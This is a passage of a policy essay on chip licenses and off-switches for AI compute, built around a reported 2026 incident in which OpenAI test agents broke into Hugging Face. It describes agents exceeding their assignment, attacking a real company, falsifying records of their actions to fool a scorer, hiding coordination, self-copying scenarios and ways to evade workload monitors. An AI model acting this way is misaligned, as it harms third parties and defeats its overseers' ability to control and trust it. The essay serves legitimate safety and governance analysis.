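OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test that gives an agent a program with a specified flaw and scores it on whether it can turn the flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, the company meant to keep the agents in isolated environments with no direct internet access. It had left out some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. A research model drove most of the attack. OpenAI had trained it to be unusually persistent and never planned to release it. Some of the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

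METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account. METR is a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI systems. Two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. Their figures are approximate because they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable.

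They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of these discovered a way to leave one another messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Around 700 joined the attack.

The agents reached the internet on July 8 and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. On July 11 they got into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI says they copied four private code repositories and went from running code in one place to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Harm to customers seems to have been small. Hugging Face reported in a later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026), that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to ExploitGym and a related test.

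Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's security software, which uses AI to separate real warnings from noise, flagged the intrusion, and the company cut off the agents' access on July 13. Many of the agents had already stopped around the start of July 12, for reasons METR could not determine. On July 16, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack. The company had informed law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible.

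OpenAI had several earlier chances to step in. On June 27 a monitoring tool warned of unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were leaving one another messages, and advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5 staff found that agents had taken administrator control of a service in the research environment. Staff shut the service down, rebuilt it with some fixes, and resumed the cyber tests on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

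On July 19, OpenAI received an alert about a different intrusion, into its own systems. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on July 20 they contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced. Willison's (2026) favorite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* is that Hugging Face had already revoked them, which was how OpenAI finally learned that its agents were responsible.

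### What the agents were after

The agents were hostile in the sense that matters for a switch, because they acted against Hugging Face and against OpenAI's restrictions. This does not prove they had any lasting wish to harm people. OpenAI (2026) said in its first announcement that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym." A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things."

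METR's findings mostly support this, but it found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, whereas OpenAI and Hugging Face had first thought they wanted to steal the answers. Many agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours they had found another way to produce the required answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. METR understands that OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could apparently have submitted their answers on the first evening and passed without attacking anybody.

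OpenAI's figures also suggest that the impossible tasks contributed to the behavior. None of its models has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Some of the evidence is less reassuring. METR says agents joined the attack even though they recognized it as unethical and outside their assignment. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, so they were not just pursuing their own scores. At least 96 transcripts contain falsified records of the agents' actions. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, writes in a summary under the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, since the falsification was aimed at the scorer. But the investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in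 other circumstances.

The model's instructions and surrounding software seem to have mattered a great deal. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model broke into computer infrastructure during the same test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. Two chips could therefore hold the same model while one answers customers' questions and the other attacks a company, and a fingerprint of the weights would be identical on both.

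### Whose chips they were

Hugging Face says OpenAI ran the test on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI's report calls an internal research environment. The report also mentions services from a public cloud provider, so OpenAI may have rented some of the machines. The report does not name the data center, the type of chip or the chips' owner. It also does not say whether the models ran in the same place as the isolated environments where the agents entered their commands.

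These gaps probably make little difference to what the proposed checks would have found:

| Check | Likely result during the attack | Why it would have raised no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Operating license | Valid signature and some allowance left | OpenAI had permission to compute, and the meter counts work without regard to its purpose |
| Location check | A reply from the expected building, as quick as usual | The agents' commands traveled over the internet while the chips stayed where they were |
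| List of approved chips | Every chip on the list | Nobody had a reason to remove one |

A shutdown command would have needed a list of the chips to stop, which Hugging Face could not have written on July 13 because the agents had worked through other people's machines. Their main base was a program that an unnamed customer was running on computers rented from Modal, a cloud company. The agents had taken over the program without breaching Modal itself. An authority working from Hugging Face's records might well have started with that customer, who was also a victim.

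Shutting down the customer's machine would have removed the agents' base, but the models would have kept running on OpenAI's chips. The machine also might not have had a switch, since relaying messages and commands does not require an AI chip. Hugging Face's records contained the address of an OpenAI server, but the two companies did not connect it to the attack until they compared findings on July 20.

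### A weekly license in July 2026

Suppose every OpenAI chip had needed a new license each week, with the renewal dates spread evenly and no licenses held in reserve. Suppose also that the authority had stopped signing licenses as soon as OpenAI made the connection.

| Date | What happened | OpenAI's chips under a weekly license |
|---|---|---|
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face, which cuts them off | All running |
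| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack, with the model unknown | All running |
| July 19 | OpenAI receives an alert and begins stopping the test | All still licensed |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack | The authority refuses further renewals |
| July 23 | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work using the research model's family | About 43% have lost their licenses |
| July 27 | | The last licenses expire |
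| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from that family | All stopped two days earlier |

The last chips would have stopped two weeks after the attack ended. OpenAI could act much sooner because it controlled the test. Its responders began stopping the active runs about five and a half hours after the alert on July 19, before they knew that Hugging Face was involved. Refusing renewals on July 20 would have needed up to seven more days to take full effect.

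Perfect detection would not have rescued the weekly license. About 2.4 days passed between the first disclosure of Hugging Face's confidential data and the last action the company could reconstruct. If an authority had somehow known everything at the first moment and refused all of OpenAI's renewals, only

2.4 ÷ 7 ≈ 34%

of the chips would have stopped by the time the attack was over. A direct shutdown command could have been fast enough.

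The last row of the table is the best evidence for the license. OpenAI overlooked a little-used version of the model for several days after reporting that it had shut down the rest. A license that expired on every chip would have stopped that version even if no one had found it. It would also have stopped everything else OpenAI was running on those chips, possibly including ChatGPT.

### Other companies' agents

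Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed a similar problem on July 30. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), three of its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests that went back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The earliest test took place at least 13 weeks before the announcement, so a weekly license would have come up for renewal about 13 times while the authority had no public reason to refuse.

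There are probably many smaller cases. The Decoder, a news site, reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants the companies to log such events systematically and to let outsiders investigate the most serious ones.

This record can't show what share of hostile systems run on authorized chips, because it comes from companies that are large, lawful and willing to publish. A smuggler whose agents attacked someone would have a strong reason to keep quiet, and the victim might never find out whose chips had run the model. The incidents do show that hostile systems have run on authorized chips, where a rule based on authorization would miss them. OpenAI lost control of its own models during a standard test of their dangerous abilities, which also undermines the idea that hostile AI will come mainly from people hiding from regulators.

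### Copies on other people's chips

In the July attack, the agents sent commands to outside systems while the models stayed on OpenAI's chips. OpenAI's report describes no copying of the models. If a model had copied its weights to machines elsewhere, OpenAI could not have ended the attack by stopping its test.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured parts of this ability in *RepliBench* (2025), a set of 86 tasks. It found that models of the time could rent machines from cloud companies and copy weights out past simple security measures. They had more trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running for long periods, and the Institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of copying themselves. OpenAI cites a more recent evaluation by the Institute in which models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain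 long, complicated cyber operations.

Identity checks make it harder for a model to rent chips in its own name, but a model can avoid them by taking over the account of someone who has already passed. The July agents repeatedly used credentials that belonged to real people, though not to get AI chips.

Suppose a drug company lawfully rents 64 AI chips in an approved data center, and one weekend a hostile model takes over its account and loads a copy of itself onto the chips. The chips still have valid licenses and are in the right building. A background check would confirm that the customer is a real drug company with a plausible use for them. The only sign of trouble might be a rise in use at an unusual hour, which could also happen if the company started a large job before going home.

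If the authority finds out and withdraws the licenses, it stops the copy and the drug company's research. This shutdown would be both correct and wrongful, unlike those of the invented clusters in the previous example, which were one or the other. The company and the cloud provider would be glad to help, and the provider could disconnect the rented machines at once. Withdrawing the licenses would matter only if neither could or would act.

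Speed matters more against a model that keeps copying itself. Suppose each copy makes one new copy every *T* days, investigators need *D* days to find a copy, and it runs for another *L* days before it stops. On average, a copy then leaves

(*D* + *L*) ÷ *T*

successors. If the result is above 1, the number of copies grows, and if it is below 1, the model eventually dies out. On a weekly license the average remaining time is 3.5 days. On a license that lasts half a day, it is a quarter of a day. For a model that makes one new copy a week, this gives:

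| Time to find each copy | Weekly license | Half-day license | Provider disconnects it at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1.50 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 1 day | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face seven days after the attack ended. If investigators take that long to find each copy, no license is short enough to shrink the number of copies, but even the weekly license is short enough if they find each copy within a day. Finding copies quickly therefore helps more than shortening the license, although a shorter license also helps. This assumes that each copy makes one more a week, which is slow for a model whose weights can cross a fast connection in minutes. If each copy made one a day, investigators who took a day to find each copy could at best hold the number steady.

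### When nobody knows who is attacking

Before an authority withdraws a license, it has to decide who or what is behind an attack. *Infinite Potential*, a RAND report (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025), describes four runs of an exercise about this problem. In each two-hour session, participants played senior members of the U.S. National Security Council and first faced a massive cyberattack that the government was struggling to trace. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through digital systems worldwide.

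The players wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else, so they gave high priority to identifying the attacker quickly. Many also thought an effective response might be almost impossible if the attacker was a rogue AI that had already spread so widely.

The exercise can't show how hard it is to tell a rogue AI from a foreign government, because the designers withheld the answer in the first round. The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence, though it is mixed. Hugging Face recognized within days that an AI system was carrying out the attack, but it could not tell whose model it was or whether a person had ordered the attack. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, writes on Schneier on Security that the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company.

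License records would not have settled the question. A foreign intelligence service could rent chips through a front company, a criminal could use a stolen account, and a hostile model could take over a drug company's machines. The chips would have valid licenses in all three cases.

RAND's players also wanted a way to find compromised systems, track them and shut them down, and they thought the United States had not planned for this. Chips with off-switches could help with the shutdown. Without them, the options against an AI that has spread around the world look grim. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND study, examined three that a country could in principle carry out quickly and on its own: detonating a nuclear weapon high above the Earth to damage electronics over a large area, shutting down the global internet, or releasing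 specialized AI programs to fight the rogue one. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), the study concluded that none of the three is reliable and that each could do enormous damage.

Letting licenses expire is far gentler than any of these, but nobody can improvise it in a crisis, because manufacturers would have to build the license check into the chips beforehand. If the internet were also shut down, chips that renewed their licenses online would stop within a week or so, including those that hospitals and emergency services were using to cope with the crisis.

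### The case for a license that someone can revoke

Defenders of licensing can accept nearly all of this and reply that a license was never supposed to detect a hostile AI. Security software, a victim or an investigator does that, and the license gives an authority a way to act on what they find. In July, Hugging Face's software detected the attack. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, though it designed that monitoring with hindsight.

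Once someone detects a problem, an operator usually has more precise tools than a license. Axios describes one from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that can halt a single request, session or agent, or an entire company's account. To be useful, the license would have to do something these tools can't, and it might in three situations.

Licensing could help when the operator makes a bad decision. OpenAI's staff let the test continue on June 27, and the company restarted it on July 7 even though agents had just taken control of one of its services. An outside authority could have insisted on a pause by withholding licenses. But the authority would have had to know what was happening, and OpenAI says even the leaders in charge of its response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages. A duty to report such incidents would have been at least as important as the power to stop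 the chips.

An operator can also lose control of its own systems. On July 19, agents using a different internal model gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research computing. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI still stopped them, but a more capable or determined group might have disabled the controls first. An expiring license has an advantage here because an authority outside the company renews it. That authority would still have to refuse renewal, since agents that controlled OpenAI's servers could send ordinary renewal requests.

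The third case is when copies are running in places that nobody has found. The authority would then have to refuse licenses very broadly, which might also stop the people fighting the attack. Hugging Face used AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but the work was blocked by their safety filters, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It finished the analysis with an openly available Chinese model on its own infrastructure, which a general halt would also have shut down.

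## Harmless systems shut down, by accident and on purpose

A general halt in July 2026 would have stopped the model that Hugging Face was using to investigate the attack on the company, but an authority could at least have considered that before ordering the halt. When a chip stops because a renewal request went to the wrong address, nobody has considered the consequences. An authority could also deliberately stop a harmless system to hurt its owner, and a licensed chip halts in the same way whatever the reason.

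### O2's expired certificate

Equipment that depends on signed files with an expiry date is already common, and it sometimes fails by accident. One such file is a *security certificate*, which confirms the identity of a device or program until a set date. In December 2018, a certificate expired in software that the Swedish company Ericsson had supplied to O2, a British mobile operator. The software, which tracked customers' connections as they moved around the network, stopped working.

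Ofcom's *O2 network outage* (2019), a decision by the British communications regulator, gives a timeline of the outage. The certificate expired at 4:30 a.m. on December 6. O2's incident team started work within 20 minutes, but finding a fix that worked took about 12 hours. O2 restored its 2G and 3G services by 9:30 p.m. and finished restoring 4G at 3:12 the next morning, almost 23 hours after the failure. The outage affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, as well as customers of smaller companies that use its network.

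Other operators ran the same software. iTnews' *Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages* reports that tens of millions of subscribers of O2 and Japan's SoftBank lost mobile data. The failure reached more than 11 countries (Daffron and Quantrill, 2018, *Expired certificates to blame in O2 outage*).

Ofcom concluded that O2 had not broken its legal obligations. Ericsson had written the certificate directly into the software, and nobody had told O2 that this was a risk. O2 tested new software before accepting it, but its tests weren't designed to find this kind of error.

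Petrie's chip licenses would fail less abruptly than Ericsson's certificate, which had a single end date and so stopped the software everywhere at once. A license that counts clock cycles runs out at a different time on each chip, depending on when the chip started using it. If licenses lasted 6.8 days, renewals were evenly spread and chips held no spare licenses, a 23-hour outage at the authority would stop about 14% of the chips.

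Losing 14% of the chips could still ruin a week's work, because a large training run usually needs all of them and would be interrupted until staff rearranged the computation. If an owner switched on a new cluster in one afternoon, all its licenses might also run out within hours of each other. Diagnosis should at least be quicker than it was at O2, because under Petrie's firmware design a chip without a license sends an error message.

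### How much running time to keep in reserve

Petrie would make licenses last for days and, ideally, let a chip in the firmware design store several so that it doesn't stop unnecessarily between licenses. Both measures protect harmless owners by giving them permission in advance, but they also give that permission to a hostile model on the same chips.

Suppose every owner keeps a reserve of *R* days of permission and renews every *P* days. A chip then has between *R* and *R* + *P* days left at any moment. If renewals stop, whether because the authority's servers fail or because it deliberately refuses them all, no chip stops for the first *R* days. If renewals do not resume, the last chip stops after *R* + *P* days.

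| Reserve | Renewal | First chips stop | Last chips stop | Share stopped by a 23-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Every 12 hours | At once | After 12 hours | 100% |
| None | Every 6.8 days | At once | After 6.8 days | 14% |
| 1 day | Daily | After 1 day | After 2 days | None |
| 7 days | Weekly | After 7 days | After 14 days | None |

A one-day reserve with daily renewals would survive an outage as long as O2's and let the authority stop every chip within two days, but it doesn't suit either of Petrie's designs very well. If a chip in the firmware design had 100 fuses and burned one for each license, daily renewals would use them up in 100 days.

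The embedded design has no such limit, but its blocks need new licenses after every loss of power. If a storm cut both a data center's power and its outside connection, the chips could not restart when the power came back, however much reserve they had held before the storm.

Backup channels, such as satellite links or hand-carried storage, are a better remedy than long licenses because they shorten accidental outages without delaying a deliberate shutdown. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* gives the size of the nonces as roughly 10 kilobytes, presumably for one chip, so the requests from a cluster of 100,000 chips would total about a gigabyte and fit on a memory stick. According to the paper, though, some owners of isolated data centers are likely to worry that outgoing messages could leak their secrets.

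### Clerical errors, faulty blocks and lost keys

A cluster of 100,000 chips that uses 14,700 licenses a day will use about 5.4 million a year. If one license in a million contained the wrong device ID, around five chips a year would stop, and the owner might hardly notice them among ordinary hardware failures. An error in the list of approved companies would be far worse, because an official who confused two companies with similar names could stop all 100,000 chips with one entry.

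The embedded design also has a less obvious weakness. Because the chip can't easily do without any of its blocks, a single defective one can spoil the computation for an honest owner. Suppose each block has a one-in-a-million chance of a permanent fault. The chance that all 10,000 blocks on a chip work is

0.999999^10,000 ≈ 99%,

so about 1,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000 would be faulty. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* acknowledges that flaws in the blocks could prevent legitimate use. It argues that designers can manage the risk with the methods they already use for other ready-made circuits, which seems plausible, since a chip maker could test the blocks before selling the chip. A few spare paths would also help, though each one would make the lock easier to bypass.

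Losing the authority's private signing key would be much harder to repair. In the firmware design, the matching public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer could create a new key pair with the authority and send out an update. The embedded design fixes the public key in the chip's circuits so that nobody can change it. If every copy of the private key were lost, nobody could ever license those chips again. The encrypted backups the paper recommends make such a loss less likely, but each backup is also another copy that could be stolen.

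### The trains that stopped at independent workshops

A dispute over Polish trains shows how somebody might use a location check for a purpose unrelated to security. In 2022, Lower Silesian Railways, a regional operator, reported that four of its Impuls trains would not start. According to Railway Technology, the operator sent the trains to an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), instead of their manufacturer, Newag.

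According to RAILTARGET, SPS coupled a working train to one standing in the workshop to tow it away, and the working train stopped as well. Another Impuls stopped in very similar circumstances at a workshop in Szczecin. The railway had to change its timetable and find replacement trains. Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but 20,000 pages of documentation contained no mention of one. SPS faced a penalty of several thousand zloty for each day of delay, so it hired the hacker group Dragon Sector.

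According to *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026), an article from the Polish technology site Spider's Web, Dragon Sector examined the software and reported that some of the trains contained deliberate locks. One lock disabled a train if it stood idle for too many days. Another used GPS to disable a train at the sites of independent workshops. The hackers got the trains running again.

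Newag has consistently denied programming its trains to punish owners for using other workshops. It accuses SPS and the hackers of interfering with the software and says outside interference could endanger passengers. *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reports that Newag sued both in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement. The case opened on August 28, 2024, with Newag demanding almost 6 million zloty (about 1.4 million euros). According to Woźniak's *Newag admits*, the company has conceded that Dragon Sector did not modify the trains' software.

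According to Spider's Web, by March 2026 Newag was seeking more than 6.4 million zloty in a suit in Warsaw and more than 5.1 million in a second suit in Gdańsk. Some defendants are individual members of the research team. Poland's competition authority has opened an inquiry into Newag's business practices. The article mentions no judgment in either suit.

If Dragon Sector is right, the GPS lock worked as its programmer intended. It correctly detected that the trains were at independent workshops, and a more accurate location check would only have made the abuse more reliable. The idle-day counter was cruder, since a train may stand still for weeks for many reasons, including a shortage of spare parts.

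Lower Silesian Railways had bought the trains and had a right to run them, but it learned why they had stopped only after a workshop paid specialists to study the software. The workshop and the specialists then ended up in court. An authority that disabled chips openly would be easier to challenge, but an owner would still need to learn the real reason for a refusal.

### Refusing renewal to a rival, a critic or an ally

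A licensing authority could do something similar without a hidden lock, by refusing to renew a license. The target might be a company that competes with a minister's friends, a newspaper that runs its own models, or an ally that has just raised its tariffs. The US government has already changed its export rules for Nvidia's chips several times for reasons of trade and diplomacy. An operating license would let a government put the same kind of pressure on customers who had already installed their chips.

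Delay would be enough. Suppose a chip earns its owner $2 an hour. If an authority held up the renewals for a cluster of 100,000 chips and the whole cluster stood idle for a week, the owner would lose

100,000 × 168 × $2 ≈ $34 million.

The authority could then approve the renewals, apologize for the backlog and never admit to having refused anything.

Giving the decision to somebody else changes who can abuse it. Petrie doesn't want chip manufacturers to approve licenses, but he suggests they could distribute approved ones from their existing servers. Even without government powers, which Newag also lacked, a manufacturer could then stop a customer's chips by failing to deliver the licenses.

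Published rules and a right of appeal are the usual remedies for arbitrary decisions, and they would work best for planned refusals. The rules could require the authority to state its reasons and let the owner appeal before the current license expires. To prevent a shutdown, the appeal would also have to be decided by then. An owner with a week left on his license who wins his appeal after a month still loses about three weeks of computing.

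Letting chips run until the appeal ends would solve that problem, but a hostile model could also run until then. As a compromise, emergency refusals could take effect immediately and lapse after a few days unless a court or a second agency confirmed them. The authority could still do harm during those days, but it couldn't keep a critic's machines off for a year without that confirmation.

### If an intruder controls the renewals

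The licensing authority could also lose control of its system, perhaps to a misaligned AI, as Sastry and colleagues warned. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* says that attackers must not be able to use the security blocks to prevent legitimate use, but doesn't name an AI among the possible attackers.

An intruder would need the signing key to license a hostile model's chips, but could shut down somebody else's without it. Signatures prevent forgery but don't ensure that messages arrive, so anyone who controls the server that receives renewal requests can stop chips by discarding their requests.

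A hostile AI in that position could keep its own chips licensed while letting the licenses of anyone likely to resist it run out. Its targets could include security companies and investigators who use AI, as Hugging Face did in July. It would have good reason to be selective, because if every chip in the world stopped, everybody would know something was wrong. In the invented example of 10,000 clusters, 499 harmless ones already lack licenses for ordinary reasons, so ten more would be easy to mistake for late paperwork.

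How long the damage lasts depends on the design. The authority would probably keep its key in a *hardware security module*, a device that signs messages without revealing the key. An intruder could then use the key only while in control of the module. This protection is strong in the embedded design because nonces prevent the intruder from signing licenses in advance, so the intruder would get no more licenses once the authority regained control.

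The firmware design doesn't use nonces, so an intruder could sign licenses for years ahead. Running 10,000 chips for five years on 6.8-day licenses would take about 2.7 million licenses, which the module could produce in 45 minutes at 1,000 signatures a second. The manufacturer could respond with new firmware that rejected the old key, but the intruder's accomplices would not install it, and their chips would go on accepting the stockpiled licenses.

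Somebody who stole the manufacturer's key could sign firmware that omitted the license check, so he wouldn't need licenses. Petrie warns that an attacker might get the same result by persuading an employee to insert a backdoor. The firmware design therefore relies on one company to protect its key and watch its staff, however carefully regulators protect their own keys.

### Several signers and separate keys

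Each of the proposed safeguards deals with a different abuse and leaves others possible:

| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Several signers for each license | One thief or corrupt official licensing hostile or smuggled chips | A signer whose approval is essential can block renewals |
| Separate keys for batches of chips | One stolen or lost key affecting every chip | An authority can still refuse to license a whole batch |
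| Published rules and appeal | Arbitrary refusals by officials who obey the law | Delay, emergency powers and intruders |
| The same signatures for every chip | Favoring or punishing particular owners | A refusal that stops everyone |

Petrie suggests that a license might need the signatures of several regulators, either all of them or a fraction such as two thirds. If a license needs *k* signatures out of *n*, thieves must steal *k* keys to forge one. But if *n* − *k* + 1 of the signers refuse or lose their keys, nobody can get a license.

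Suppose each signer has a 1% chance of having its key stolen in a given year and a separate 1% chance of losing it, and that these events are independent. The numbers are invented, but they show how the two risks pull against each other:

| Signatures needed | Chance that thieves can license chips | Chance that lost keys stop all licensing | Refusals needed to stop all licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
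| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 3% | 1 |

Requiring all three signatures almost eliminates the danger of theft, but it triples the danger of loss and gives each signer a veto over everyone's chips. Requiring two of the three signatures protects against both theft and loss better than relying on a single signer, but this assumes that the three signers are independent. Three agencies of one government may have separate keys and still take orders from the same president, and three countries may store their keys in the same model of security module with the same flaw.

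*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends separate keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage from any one theft. With 20 equal batches, a stolen key would license only 5% of the chips. Using 20 keys instead of one would also raise the chance of losing at least one from 1% to about 18%, if each key had a 1% chance of being lost, though each loss would stop only 5% of the chips.

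This is probably a good trade, because a small failure is easier to survive than a total one. But it is hard to combine with the paper's advice to build the public key into the circuits, because each batch would presumably need slightly different masks to print the chips. Batches could also make it easier to apply political pressure. If one batch had gone entirely to Japan, an authority could stop Japan's chips by no longer using a single key.

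### Signatures for all chips or none

*d/acc* (2025), an essay on defensive technology by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, describes a scheme that would take away the power to choose which AI machines keep running. AI hardware for industrial use would contain a trusted chip that let it run only if three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military affiliation, signed every week. The signatures would not be specific to a device, so any set that kept one machine running would work on all the others. The signers could not practically authorize a friend's machines without authorizing everybody else's.

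Buterin presents this as a way to pause AI development, to be used only if legal liability for harm proved too weak. He wants to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks militaries are the most likely source of a catastrophe with superintelligent AI, and that governments would exempt their own militaries from ordinary safety rules. Using the same signature for every chip makes such exemptions harder, and it also protects rivals, critics and allies from being singled out to lose their licenses.

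The signers could still cheat by sending the signatures privately to a favored army and telling everyone else that there was a pause. Buterin's answer is to make the hardware require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. Anyone could then use the signatures.

Stopping a government from ordering chips without the restriction would be harder. Those chips would be exempt because of how they were made, not because a licensing office had exempted them. Buterin suggests random inspections, but inspectors are least likely to get into the military data centers that worry him most.

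A message that works on every chip can't contain a nonce from one particular chip, so the signatures need another way to show that they are recent. If each set carried a week number and a chip only refused to use the same number twice, an owner could leave a chip in storage for a year, save 52 sets of signatures, and run it for a year during a pause. A secure clock would prevent this, but every chip's permission would then end at the same moment, as happened when Ericsson's certificate expired. One missed signing could stop the world's industrial AI hardware at once. All three bodies must sign, so a technical failure or a budget dispute at any one of them could cause a missed signing.

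The main drawback for stopping a hostile AI is that the authority can no longer act on what it knows about a particular system. If investigators traced a hostile model to 64 chips, the signers could only let those chips run or stop all the others with them. In the invented example, they could stop either no clusters or all 10,000, including the 9,980 harmless ones. This makes selective abuse nearly impossible, but it also means every pause wrongly disables harmless systems en masse, which only an extreme danger could justify.

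Buterin would accept this because he prefers limiting everyone equally to letting one side dominate. He calls the scheme an imperfect stopgap. He estimates that what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years, and he doesn't want kill switches in laptops.

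## Giving the switch evidence about the model

Under Buterin's scheme, nobody could stop one AI system without stopping all the others. Other researchers are instead working on ways to give the switch information about the system it would stop, such as the kind of computation on the chip, the identity of the model, the result of a safety test, or an alarm from a monitor that watches the model as it runs.

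### Recognizing training

*Workload classification* means inferring what kind of job a chip is doing from outward signs such as its power draw. It is usually used to distinguish training from *inference* (running a finished model) and from non-AI work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that cloud companies already collect some of the necessary data for billing and could compare it with what customers say they are doing.

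Ansari says classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy. The figure comes from experiments with data from the MIT Supercloud, a research cluster. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) describes the data, which includes logs of processor, memory and file use. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, the classifiers were distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. That sounds more like telling AI jobs apart than spotting training among other work. The cluster's users also presumably weren't trying to disguise their jobs.

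In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reported such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded nine readings from Nvidia's software, including power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Then, over five rounds, they disguised training and improved the classifier to detect the disguised training. They padded training with idle time, mixed it with inference and made it imitate cryptocurrency mining.

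In the last round, the evader could study the existing classifier. One trick was to run a copy of the classifier alongside the training and switch to other work whenever the copy's estimate rose too high. Such tricks escaped the existing classifier up to 94% of the time. After Rahman and Tajdari used some of these tricks to improve the classifier, it detected the other tricks 43% to 87% of the time, depending on the trick. Training is hard to hide completely because it takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text.

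However, these readings come from the owner's machine, and an owner who controls its software could forge them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this by clamping a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. The probe took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. Training stood out mainly because the chip draws power differently when it updates the weights. The four methods they tried for disguising training slowed it by 28% to 69%.

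The hardest disguise to detect was a diluted form of *LoRA*, a method that trains a small addition to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. The operator makes a few small changes between long stretches of inference. This matters for stopping hostile AI because a small change can be enough to remove a model's safety training.

A meter on a whole data center would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a method that follows this rhythm even as it drifts. The most effective way they found to hide the rhythm is to vary the amount of work between pauses. In small experiments, this took 93% more computing to train an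 equally good model.

| Study | Source of the readings | Main result | Hardest disguise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own software | 98.2% accuracy over all runs | Caught 43–87% of the time | The owner could forge the readings |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | A probe on the power cables of one chip | 97% accuracy without disguises | Caught 48–88% of the time, or at least 98% with an added rule | Inspectors need access to the hardware |
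| Kimpson and colleagues | A meter on a data center's power supply | At least 96% of undisguised training caught in five minutes | 87% of runs caught within a day | The power data is simulated |

These are good results, but a switch that acted on every alarm would still be a menace. Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier mistook other work for training in 3.06% of half-minute windows. A chip has 2,880 such windows a day, so at that rate a chip that never trained anything would set off

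2,880 × 0.0306 ≈ 88

false alarms a day. The errors would probably cluster, with some kinds of work setting off many alarms and others none. Kimpson and colleagues deal with this by combining a day of observations, which reduces false alarms to about one in a thousand runs. Even then, harmless work with a regular rhythm could trigger the alarm. One of their examples is the evaluation of models in bulk, so a company could fall under suspicion for running a lot of safety tests.

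A classifier that reliably tells training from inference would help an authority enforce a ban on large training runs without stopping everyone's chatbots. It would do much less against a hostile model, because both training and inference can be hostile or harmless. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the models were running a test, so the correct label would have been inference. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during a training run. The correct label would then have been training, which OpenAI was free to do.

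### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

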